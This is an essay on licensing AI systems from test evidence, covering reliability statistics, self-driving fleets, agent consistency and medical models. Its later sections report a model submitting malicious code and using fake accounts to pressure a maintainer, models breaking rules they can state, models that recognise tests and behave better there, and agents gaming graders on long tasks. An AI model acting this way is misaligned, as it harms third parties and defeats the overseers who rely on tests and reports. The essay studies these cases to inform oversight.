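A licensing board has to judge an AI system from a sample of cases. Suppose a system answers all 200 questions on an examination correctly. If its true error rate were 1.5%, it would have a 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of doing so. The board can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1.5%, or 15 mistakes per 1,000 questions.

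The same reasoning gives a general rule. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run leaves open any value of p for which this chance is at least 5%. The highest such value satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The system's failure rate may be far below this limit, but the test gives no evidence that it is. If the system fails once during the test, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and after two failures to about 6.3/n.

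For equipment that runs continuously, n can be a number of hours. These are the failure-free hours that testers would need for some of the required levels in aviation and road transport:

| Required level | Failure-free hours | Time for a single unit |
|---|---|---|
| One failure in 1,000 hours (aviation D) | 3,000 | 4 months |
| One in 100,000 (aviation C) | 300,000 | 34 years |
| One in 10 million (aviation B) | 30 million | 3,400 years |
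| One in 100 million (road vehicles D) | 300 million | 34,000 years |
| One in a billion (aviation A) | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

The rule assumes that the test conditions match those in service, that the system does not change, that the testers notice every failure, and that the trials are independent. A hundred landings on one clear afternoon are much weaker evidence than a hundred spread over a year, because none of the afternoon landings would be affected by fog or ice.

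### Attempts to shorten the test

Two papers from 1993 established that testing alone could not show the reliability that aviation demands. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single unit would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 units on test, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten units.

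They then examined shortcuts, such as tracking how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs and extrapolating. In a program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend had continued perfectly, the program would have reached the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

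Another shortcut is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine the outputs by voting. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see it happen. The testers might then conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability about a thousandfold. An experiment by Knight and Leveson supports Butler and Finelli's concern about this error. In it, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict.

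Testing can establish a failure rate much faster for equipment that acts rarely. If a system receives one input a day, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's target takes about 16 months instead of a million years. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so it gains nothing from this, but an emergency shutdown system might. The strictest level of IEC 61508 for occasionally used equipment allows one failure in 10,000 uses, which testers could establish with 30,000 trials without a failure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing puts a limit on the rate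 of unsafe failures, but finds that in practice the limit is too high for avionics.

### Prior evidence

The other 1993 paper, by Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester should believe after a clean run. For someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the answer is:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

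where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 clean hours, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and one chance in 100 of lasting another 99,000.

A tester with good reason to expect a reliable system can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of that strength comes from the expectation. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a tester can come away from a 1,000-hour test believing in a median time to failure of a million hours only by believing in roughly that figure beforehand.

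A developer's track record could supply some of this belief. If a company's method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and the tester again starts with no opinion, the probability that it succeeds in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that probability is 92%, which leaves a one in 12 chance that the new product misses its target. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and there was no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. A good track record and a long clean test together justify more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the gain was modest.

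Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody yet had a way to show ultra-high reliability in a system that depends on complex software. They suggested avoiding the problem, where possible, by designing the surrounding plant or vehicle so that its software does not have to be that reliable. British nuclear industry guidelines at the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability also had to have a separate safety mechanism. Littlewood and Strigini thought that avoiding the new software was usually not an option in fly-by-wire aircraft, where computers relay the pilot's commands and can guard against pilot error. They wanted any weighing of costs and benefits to allow for how little reliability anyone could demonstrate. They criticized aviation's approach because, in their account, regulators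 demanded a failure probability too low for anyone to demonstrate, and so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted".

### Simulation

Cheaper computing has since made very long tests possible. If 10,000 simulators each run 100 times faster than real time, they cover three billion hours in about four months. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that simulation had relaxed the limit on test hours. The main doubt was now about the simulator and the test oracle. They also objected that some readers had attributed a fixed limit to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, when the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

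Suppose there is a 1% chance that a simulator omits a condition in which the system fails, and that the system meets this condition and fails once in 100,000 hours. This possibility adds 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, or one failure in ten million hours, to the expected failure rate. That is 100 times the one-in-a-billion target. More simulated hours do not reduce it. Only evidence about the simulator can, such as a comparison of its predictions with real flights or journeys.

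### Road miles and large fleets

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to establish their fatality rate. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that the rate for self-driving cars is no higher, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

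That is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. To measure a death rate like the human one to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. The safer the cars are, the longer the measurement takes. Injury rates take much less driving to test because injuries are more common. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough for the clean-run test.

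The amount of testing also depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components. At that level, the limit is 0.7/n instead of 3/n, and the required distance falls from 275 million miles to about 64 million. A regulator who specifies a failure rate without a confidence level therefore hasn't specified how much testing is needed.

A fleet of 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks. But the company has to collect those miles on public roads, which puts other road users at risk. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledged that it might be impossible to gauge the cars' safety accurately until a great many were in use. Waymo's record, now about 271 million miles, provides strong evidence about injuries but still little about deaths.

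Pooling a fleet's miles also assumes that every car runs the same software. If a company with 10,000 cars updates them monthly, no version ever reaches 275 million miles. The company can count earlier miles only if it has other grounds to think that the update did no harm. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about bug fixes. A fix can introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to be highly confident that it had not, except to run the new version for a long time. The problem is at least as serious for neural networks, because retraining one can alter its behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault the developers wanted to fix.

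### Image recognition

A vision system makes thousands of decisions an hour, and any of them could be wrong. For a system that classifies ten images a second, Lohn's limit is one mistake in 36 million images, an accuracy of 0.99999997. That meets only aviation's level D, and the lowest automotive level is 1,000 times stricter.

By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 108 million images in a row without a mistake to demonstrate that accuracy. This is only 3,000 hours of video, but someone has to label the images. At five seconds per image, that would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of full-time work for one person, and the labellers would have to make almost no mistakes. Consecutive frames are also nearly identical, so the video contains far fewer than 108 million independent trials.

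Lohn calculated that, at the error rates of 2020, a classifier could have met the aviation level only by classifying at most one image every 100 hours. Better accuracy alone does not close that gap. A classifier with a thousandth of the errors would get about one image in 10,000 wrong, so at ten images a second it would still make three or four mistakes an hour. The practical remedy is to set requirements for the whole system, such as detecting a pedestrian in time to stop, instead of for single images.

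Lohn also tested the common belief that neural networks are brittle, meaning they work well within certain bounds and fail abruptly outside them. He took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and degraded them in ten ways at ten levels of severity. The methods included three kinds of blur, three kinds of visual noise, darkening, brightening, and covering part of the picture with one large patch or many small ones. He then ran five well-known networks on the degraded photographs without retraining them.

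Accuracy mostly declined gradually. With one kind of blur, it fell steadily and then levelled off well above random guessing. Many small patches, which resemble falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch that hid the same area. Two networks that coped well with noise did not cope equally well with changes in brightness. Lohn did not test people on the same pictures, but cited research in which people outperformed machines on most such changes, though not always clearly. By 2022, Hu and colleagues had found several networks that tolerated changes such as frost nearly as well as people did, on the easier task of judging whether a picture contains a car.

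If a network's accuracy declines gradually as images blur, testers can measure it at a few levels of blur and estimate it at the levels in between, whereas with sudden failures they would have to test every level. Lohn suggested grading conditions by how far they depart from the training data, estimating how often each grade occurs, and setting a failure rate for each. Suppose that 99% of a car's images are ordinary and it misreads one in 100,000 of those, while 1% show heavy snow and it misreads one in 100 of those. Snow causes about ten times as many errors as ordinary images, so testers should spend most of their effort on snow.

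With 1,000 photographs per setting, Lohn's experiment could not have distinguished an error rate of one in 1,000 from one in a million. It showed large drops in accuracy, but a safety authority also needs to know about rare errors in conditions that look ordinary.

### AI agents over repeated runs

Developers now give longer tasks to AI agents, which are models that use tools and take many steps without instructions for each one. An agent may succeed at a task one day and fail at the same task the next, whereas an image classifier that is no longer being updated can give the same answer each time it is shown the same picture.

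Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 research and file-handling tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The customer-service test originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answer keys. Where a model allowed it, the team turned off the setting that deliberately adds randomness to its output. Some variation remains even then because of rounding in the arithmetic and other work running on the same server.

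If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². Five successes in five attempts score 1, and so do five failures, because both results are perfectly repeatable. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Average consistency across tasks was low for all the models, and the newest models did not reliably improve on it in both tests. Overall reliability, a combined score that also covers robustness and how well a model's confidence matches its results, rose only slightly over two years of releases, while accuracy rose much more. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to approach a task.

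Two agents can differ in this way even if both succeed 90% of the time on average. One might always complete nine kinds of task and always fail at a tenth, so an authority could license it for the nine. The other might have a 90% chance of success at every task, which gives it only a 59% chance of completing a given task five times in a row. Restricting the second agent to certain tasks would not make it safer. Permissions limited to stated tasks, which most licensing proposals rely on, therefore work much better for consistent systems.

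The models handled technical faults such as an unresponsive tool well, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the instructions. Their stated confidence matched their overall success rate better than in earlier models. On the research tasks, though, they were not noticeably better at identifying which attempts had failed, which an agent must do to hand difficult cases to a person. The most recent models broke the airline's rules less often, and serious violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

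These results cover two sets of tasks, with one agent setup for each, and stronger models have appeared since. Five runs per task are enough to reveal inconsistency but far too few to establish a low failure rate. A model that succeeds five times out of five could still fail at that task up to 45% of the time. Even a model that completed all 26 customer-service tasks on every run could fail on up to 11% of new tasks of the same kind, because repeated runs of one task are not independent evidence about other tasks.

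### Success on longer tasks

Agents also fail more often as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* expresses this as a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks, and its new estimates for 14 models generally stayed within the earlier margins of error.

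According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data as of October 2026 put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Horizons have been doubling roughly every four months. But the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time has stayed a roughly constant fraction of the length at which they succeed half the time.

An authority would want much more than 80%. As a rough guide, suppose that an agent with a 12-hour horizon has the same chance of failing in every hour of work. Its probability of completing a task of t hours is then 0.5^(t/12), which gives:

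| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute |

The implied failure rate is nearly 6% per hour of human work, almost 60 times the figure for aviation's level D. The comparison is loose, since most failures in software tasks don't endanger anyone and real agents may not fail at a constant rate. But it shows why an agent that can often do a day's work may still be unsuitable for a ten-minute task in which one failure in 100 is too many. Under the same model, doubling the horizon halves the failure rate, so a thousandfold reduction would take ten doublings, or about three and a half years at the current pace.

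Measuring performance on long tasks has become difficult. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR needed much longer ones. Metavert also reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes because the model had got the score illegitimately. If an automatic grader reported a 50% success rate with that share of false successes, the true rate would be at most 42%.

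### Certifying against a stated failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes using sampling to formally certify AI systems. Before testing starts, an authority would publish an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then use statistical tests to show that the system stays below that probability. This keeps the required level separate from the method of proof. Levy and Perl object that neither the EU's AI Act nor the main American framework gives a number for acceptable risk.

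The tester does not need to see the system's inner workings. For each image that the network classifies correctly, a program makes many slightly altered copies and records the highest confidence the network gives any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, possibly after rescaling, the tester can use their average and spread to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did in the sample. The program repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. On small collision-avoidance networks, where an exact count is possible, the estimates were within one percentage point of that count and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours.

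Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with a camera for automatic braking and adopt aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours. The authority would divide this allowance among disturbances such as glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, according to how often cars encounter them. Levy and Perl present this as a proof of concept and leave tests on a deployed system to future work.

The chosen number is far beyond what the method can establish. Its margin for sampling error at 99% confidence is √(2.3/n), where n is the number of images. A margin of one in 100 takes about 23,000 images, which is practical, but one in a billion takes 2.3 billion billion. A computer processing a million images a second would need about 73,000 years. A one-in-a-billion event also lies about six standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A few thousand scores contain no data that far out, so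 they cannot show whether scores still follow the curve there. Agreement to within one percentage point is also too coarse to confirm a rate that small.

The tests also start only from images that the network already classifies correctly. A network that misses one pedestrian in 50 in perfect conditions could pass, so the authority would need a separate limit on ordinary errors. Levy and Perl acknowledge several other weaknesses. Random sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic flaw, the certificate does not cover unfamiliar conditions, and the bell curve often does not fit when language models are tested with typing errors. The proposal is still useful for failure rates of about one in 100 or one in 1,000 and for well-understood disturbances because, unlike a description of good development practice, it produces a claim that others can retest and refute.

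### Human examinations as samples

Supporters of licensing can reply that human examinations are also too short to establish a failure rate. A ten-mile driving test without a crash is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a crash every four miles. American drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a learner would have to drive 1.6 million miles without a crash to demonstrate average safety, which would take about 130 years at 12,000 miles a year. Authorities license people anyway, and most of them drive tolerably well. It would be inconsistent to reject a machine only because its examination was too short to establish a failure rate.

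The reply is correct about the statistics. A driving test works because the examiner already knows a lot about the candidates. Suppose that nine candidates in ten are competent, that competent ones pass 95% of the time, and that the others pass 20% of the time. The share of successful candidates who are competent is then:

0.9 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 98%

The driving test only sorts candidates into competent and not competent. The authority knows the low crash rate of competent drivers from decades of records on millions of licensed drivers, and it assumes that the new driver will be like them. In Littlewood and Strigini's terms, nearly all the confidence comes from prior belief, which in this case is supported by a great deal of evidence.

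None of the numbers in that calculation can be assumed to hold for a machine. For a new AI system, nobody knows what share of similar systems are competent, how often an incompetent one would pass, or how those that pass go on to perform. The closest equivalent to a population of licensed drivers is an earlier version with a long service record, provided the new version behaves like it. Software certification also lacks enough test hours, and it compensates with evidence about how the software was developed. A board that passes a machine on a short examination has no comparable basis for confidence unless it also examines how the developers built the system or can show that its assumptions about human candidates hold for the machine.

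## Whether the assumptions behind human licences hold for machines

A driving examiner who passes a learner relies on several assumptions that the test did not check. The examiner assumes that the learner has the ordinary abilities of an adult and will drive afterwards much as they drove in the test. The examiner also assumes that the thousands of other people who passed that month do not all share one dangerous habit, and that the prospect of losing the licence will discourage bad driving. Long experience with human drivers supports these assumptions, but they may not hold for a machine. An authority that wanted to license one would have to test each assumption or replace it with another safeguard.

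### Abilities that nobody examines

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, by the computer scientist Michael Fisher and colleagues, offers a method for finding what a human licence leaves untested. They list what the licence tests, what is taken for granted in any person, and what the designers of the controls and displays assumed about the user. They also list the relevant laws and the occasions when a good operator would break one.

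Software may need a different test even for an ability that the licence covers. A written examination suits pilots because human memory is limited, so candidates have to reason about the subject to answer the questions. Software could store every answer and still be unable to use the knowledge in flight. Fisher and colleagues would instead test it in scenarios that it can handle only by applying a given rule, or prove mathematically that it always obeys the rule.

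They would treat priorities in a similar way. If a drone is about to crash, its remote pilot should warn air traffic control and cross into a forbidden zone over empty land, instead of obeying the boundary and crashing in a populated area. If the software contains explicit rules for that choice, engineers can verify them. If not, testers have to stage the emergency and observe what the drone does.

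Untested abilities are harder to deal with because people rarely notice that they rely on them. A pilot knows that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and may recognise an unfamiliar sound as a bad sign even though no simulator reproduces it. Nobody examines pilots on whether they would crash on purpose, because the authority counts on their wish to stay alive.

The rules for pilots also rely on common sense. No rule requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has two wings, because the pilot will notice if one comes off. Software might detect only that the aircraft had become unstable, and then attempt a manoeuvre that needs both wings. In a real case that Fisher and colleagues cite, an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts, but the pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely.

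An authority could adapt licensing by turning each of these assumptions into a test. For example, it could list 100 everyday abilities and run 300 simulated scenarios for each. If the software never failed, the 3/n rule would limit the failure rate for each ability to about 1%, and 30,000 simulations take little compute. A narrow licence would shorten the list, since software that flies only at cruising altitude does not need the landing abilities that a human pilot must have to qualify.

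The tests would not cover abilities that nobody listed because they seemed too obvious to mention. Accident reports would reveal some of these omissions, but too late to prevent those accidents. As with evidence-based licensure, the authority would also end up writing much of the missing specification.

### Examination scores and real patients

A medical licensing examination is based on the assumption that a candidate who answers questions well will also do well with patients. A randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), is one piece of evidence against this assumption for language models.

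Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in Britain to deal with up to two cases each as if they were the patient. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to get help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

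When given the full cases directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better at choosing a response than people without a model, and worse at naming a condition.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of the conversations. When they failed to, it was often because users had left out symptoms. Users also had to choose among the models' suggestions, most of which were wrong, and frequently chose badly. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

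Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark on 236 licensing-style questions about the conditions in the ten cases. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another language model, predicted the results little better. They named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, but they did well in different cases from real people.

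The models date from 2024, and the participants acted out written cases without the fear or pain of a real illness. The study also did not measure how the same people would have done after talking to a doctor, who might have drawn out the missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical questions, but think it unclear whether people using those models will do better. The study's results are therefore a poor guide to current models, but examinations did not predict those results, which is still a problem for any board that relies on examinations.

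Language models were still weak at taking a history in a more recent comparison. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 language models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts in simulated psychiatric consultations. The trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 percentage points on objective measures of competence. The best models were rated as highly as the experts, or higher, for empathy, diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment, but the experts did better at interviewing. The patients were simulated, so the study of real users is a reason for caution about these results too.

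The supervised residency in the medical proposals could fill this gap if the board measures patient outcomes as well as the quality of the model's answers. The board would also have to test the model in the arrangement it intends to permit, because a model's score when it works alone can overstate how well it will work with a patient or a doctor. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists who used AI read chest X-rays no better than those who did not, and both groups did worse than the AI alone.

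### Stating a rule and following it

Examiners also ask candidates about rules, and assume that people who know a rule will mostly follow it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested the hacking skills of several AI models. The test had internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Claude Mythos 5, made by Anthropic, was asked to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

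In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. On a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to that summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

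After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested often attacked in situations where the models answered, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. For three of the six, this mismatch between answers and actions was clear only with some wordings of the question.

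An oral examination would have shown that Mythos 5 could state the rule, but not that it would follow the rule while working on a difficult task. People also break rules they know, which is partly why police patrol the roads. Instead of asking a machine about rules, a licensing board could give it long tasks in which breaking a rule is the easiest way to succeed. The Mythos 5 results come only from cybersecurity tasks, so the board would need to build tests for the job it was licensing.

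### Models that recognise a test

Long realistic tests also have a weakness, because a model may work out that it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, another newer Anthropic model, in none.

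Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute this large apparent improvement to better training, because the newer models also recognised the test more often. In the models' written reasoning, Mythos 5 considered whether its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

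A short calculation shows how much this could matter. Let r be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test and behaves perfectly, and m the rate at which it misbehaves when it does not. Then:

observed rate of misbehaviour = (1 − r) × m

If the model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the rest, testers will see misbehaviour in 1% of runs. In service, where it isn't being tested, the rate would be 10%.

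A model that concludes its surroundings are simulated may also do things it would avoid if it thought the consequences were real. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, so testers cannot tell how it would have behaved on the real internet. Anthropic had the same problem in September, when two of its newer models took harmful actions in a replica of an earlier incident, but only after stating that the setting was simulated.

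Human candidates know when they are taking a driving test, and many drive more carefully because of it. This has a limited effect on the result, because the test mainly measures skill, and a learner who cannot park still cannot park when an examiner is watching. But a model that often breaks a rule it is able to follow can pass a test of conduct by following the rule during the test.

An authority could measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by running the same test with and without a clue that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment of this kind, using one task that invited cheating. When an added line told the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%.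 The author calls the work very tentative. If a model already suspects a test without the extra line, the comparison will understate the effect.

For a model with a large gap, the board should give little weight to the examination and more to records of real work, which the model is less likely to treat as a test. Those records accumulate only after the model has permission to work, so its early permissions would have to be narrow and its work closely supervised.

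### Faults shared by every copy

Suppose that each of 10,000 newly licensed drivers has a one in 10,000 chance of having some dangerous fault, such as not knowing that they must stop for a school bus. Compare them with 10,000 cars that all run the same model, which has the same one in 10,000 chance of the fault:

| | 10,000 drivers | 10,000 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number with the fault | 1 | 1 |
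| Chance that none has it | 37% | 99.99% |
| Chance that more than ten have it | About 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that all have it | Effectively zero | 1 in 10,000 |

The drivers' faults are independent, so a city will almost always have a few bad drivers and never 10,000. The copies of the driving software are usually all free of the fault, but there is a small chance that all of them have it. An authority that cares only about the average number of faults has no reason to prefer either group. One that cares about total harm has a reason to prefer the drivers if 10,000 simultaneous failures would do more than 10,000 times the harm of one, for instance because the city would run out of ambulances.

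Whether copies of the same software fail at the same time depends on what triggers the fault. newmobility.news' *No driver, no excuse* reports that US accident investigators documented at least 24 occasions in Austin, Texas, on which Waymo's robotaxis passed stopped school buses. Waymo had to issue a software recall. The cars encountered school buses at different times, so the earlier incidents gave the company and the authorities some warning. During a major blackout in San Francisco, by contrast, several Waymo cars stalled in busy intersections and blocked emergency crews. A blackout affects the whole fleet at once, so the first stalled car gives no useful warning about the others.

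Sharing one model also has advantages. A police officer who stops a driver for passing a school bus corrects one driver, while a software repair can correct every car in the fleet. A shared model can also be tested more thoroughly. If an authority can run three million trials, it can give each of 10,000 drivers only 300, and a driver who completes them without failure has a failure rate with an upper bound of about 1%. If it runs all three million on a single model without failure, the upper bound is about one in a million for every copy.

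This was Lohn's main reason for preferring software standards, but the advantage is smaller than it looks if the tests omit something. An omission from the test of a shared model affects every copy, whereas ten thousand drivers are tested by many examiners on different roads, so one examiner's blind spot affects only some of them.

Licensing could limit the damage by capping the number of copies that may run a new version until it has a record. Suppose a new version has a fault that causes a crash once in 10,000 hours, each car drives ten hours a day, and the company needs a week to find the cause. If 10,000 cars have the new version, they will have about 70 crashes in that week. If only 100 cars have it, they will probably have one or none. But the first crash in the smaller fleet will take about ten days on average instead of a few hours, so a cap slows the introduction of good versions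 along with bad ones.

Lohn notes that authorities already approve self-driving cars in limited numbers and confined places to see how they perform. He considers this less useful for nuclear power plants, where a single complete failure could be a catastrophe. A limited trial would not have helped much with the blackout either, unless a blackout had happened during the trial. An authority worried about events that affect every car at once would have to simulate them, or prevent one company's model from carrying most of a city's traffic.

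### Updates and re-examination

A human licence can last for years because the holder changes slowly, but a model can change a lot overnight. Despite their similar names, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code 200 times as often as Mythos 5.1 in the Institute's simulated challenges. Some of the difference may be because the models recognised the test. Even so, a licence based on one version's record would be close to worthless as evidence about the other. The later version did better here, but an update could equally make a model worse.

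Under the simplest rule, each update would suspend the licence until the new version passed the examination. An automated examination is easy to repeat, but other evidence takes longer to replace, and a year of supervised service would take another year. California's new rules for self-driving vehicles, which took effect in 2026, require up to 500,000 miles of testing, depending on the vehicle's weight. By the 3/n rule, 500,000 miles without an injury would rule out only rates above six injuries per million miles, nearly eight times the American average that RAND used. Repeating the whole distance after every monthly update would be expensive for the manufacturer and provide little assurance.

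Comparing versions can make better use of old evidence. The manufacturer could run both versions through the same million recorded traffic situations and have people review only those in which the cars behaved differently. If the cars differed in one situation in 1,000, people would have 1,000 cases to judge instead of a million. If none of the differences made things worse, the authority could reasonably apply part of the old version's record to the new one. The comparison would miss any change that shows up only in situations nobody recorded, and a model whose output varies from run to run would produce many differences unrelated to the update.

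Strict re-examination can also delay an urgent repair. If a fleet is driving past stopped school buses, each week spent testing the new version keeps the old one on the road for another week. An authority could resolve this by restricting the old version at once while the company tests the repair, for example by keeping the cars away from schools at the start and end of the school day. Such a restriction is easier to enforce on machines than on people because the company can build it into the software.

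### Penalties for a driverless car

In 2025, a Waymo car made an illegal U-turn in front of two police officers in San Bruno, California. They stopped it, found nobody in the driver's seat and had to let it go, because state law allowed traffic citations only for human drivers. In April 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for self-driving vehicles, announced the state's response in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

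Since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who sees an autonomous car apparently break a traffic law may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. According to Public.law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, the notice identifies the alleged violation, the time and place, and the car's number plate, and the manufacturer must send it to the DMV within 72 hours. Wheelfront points out that the notices carry no fine, although some news reports have called them fines. An earlier version of the law would have had the manufacturer cited for the violation, as LegiScan's *CA AB1777* records.

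A traffic fine might not have made much difference. Suppose a fault leads to 1,000 fines a year, at $500 each, and costs $2 million to repair. A company that counted only the fines would save money for the first four years by leaving the fault alone. The company has much more to lose from the DMV's other powers. The department can suspend or revoke its permit, or limit how many cars it runs and where, how fast and in what weather they drive, according to the law firm West Coast Trial Lawyers. The notices matter mainly as evidence for using those powers.

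The threat of suspension, which would take away a freedom or a livelihood, may be enough to make a human driver stop at a red light. A driving network does not respond to that threat, so it has to influence the manufacturer earlier, when managers decide how much to spend on testing or whether to release a version. This fits the FAA's view that designers are responsible for automated functions, and the medical proposals that shift liability to developers as systems gain autonomy.

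Suspending a single car would achieve little, since other cars running the same software version have the same fault. Suspending the version stops all of them, which protects the public more completely than any action against one driver could. It may also leave thousands of passengers without transport, or a rural clinic without anyone to see patients. An authority may hesitate to suspend a version for that reason, and a company that expects this will not fear suspension much. Partial restrictions are therefore more credible than a complete ban, and the authority could require suppliers of important services to keep an older approved version or human staff in reserve.

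The authority also has to decide what to license. If it licenses a model, a company could retire the suspended version, release a slightly different one under a new name and start with a clean record. In California, the manufacturer applies for the permit to deploy its vehicles, so violations can stay on the company's record from one version to the next. This works only if a company controls all the copies. For a model that anyone can download and run, the authority could license only those who put it to use.

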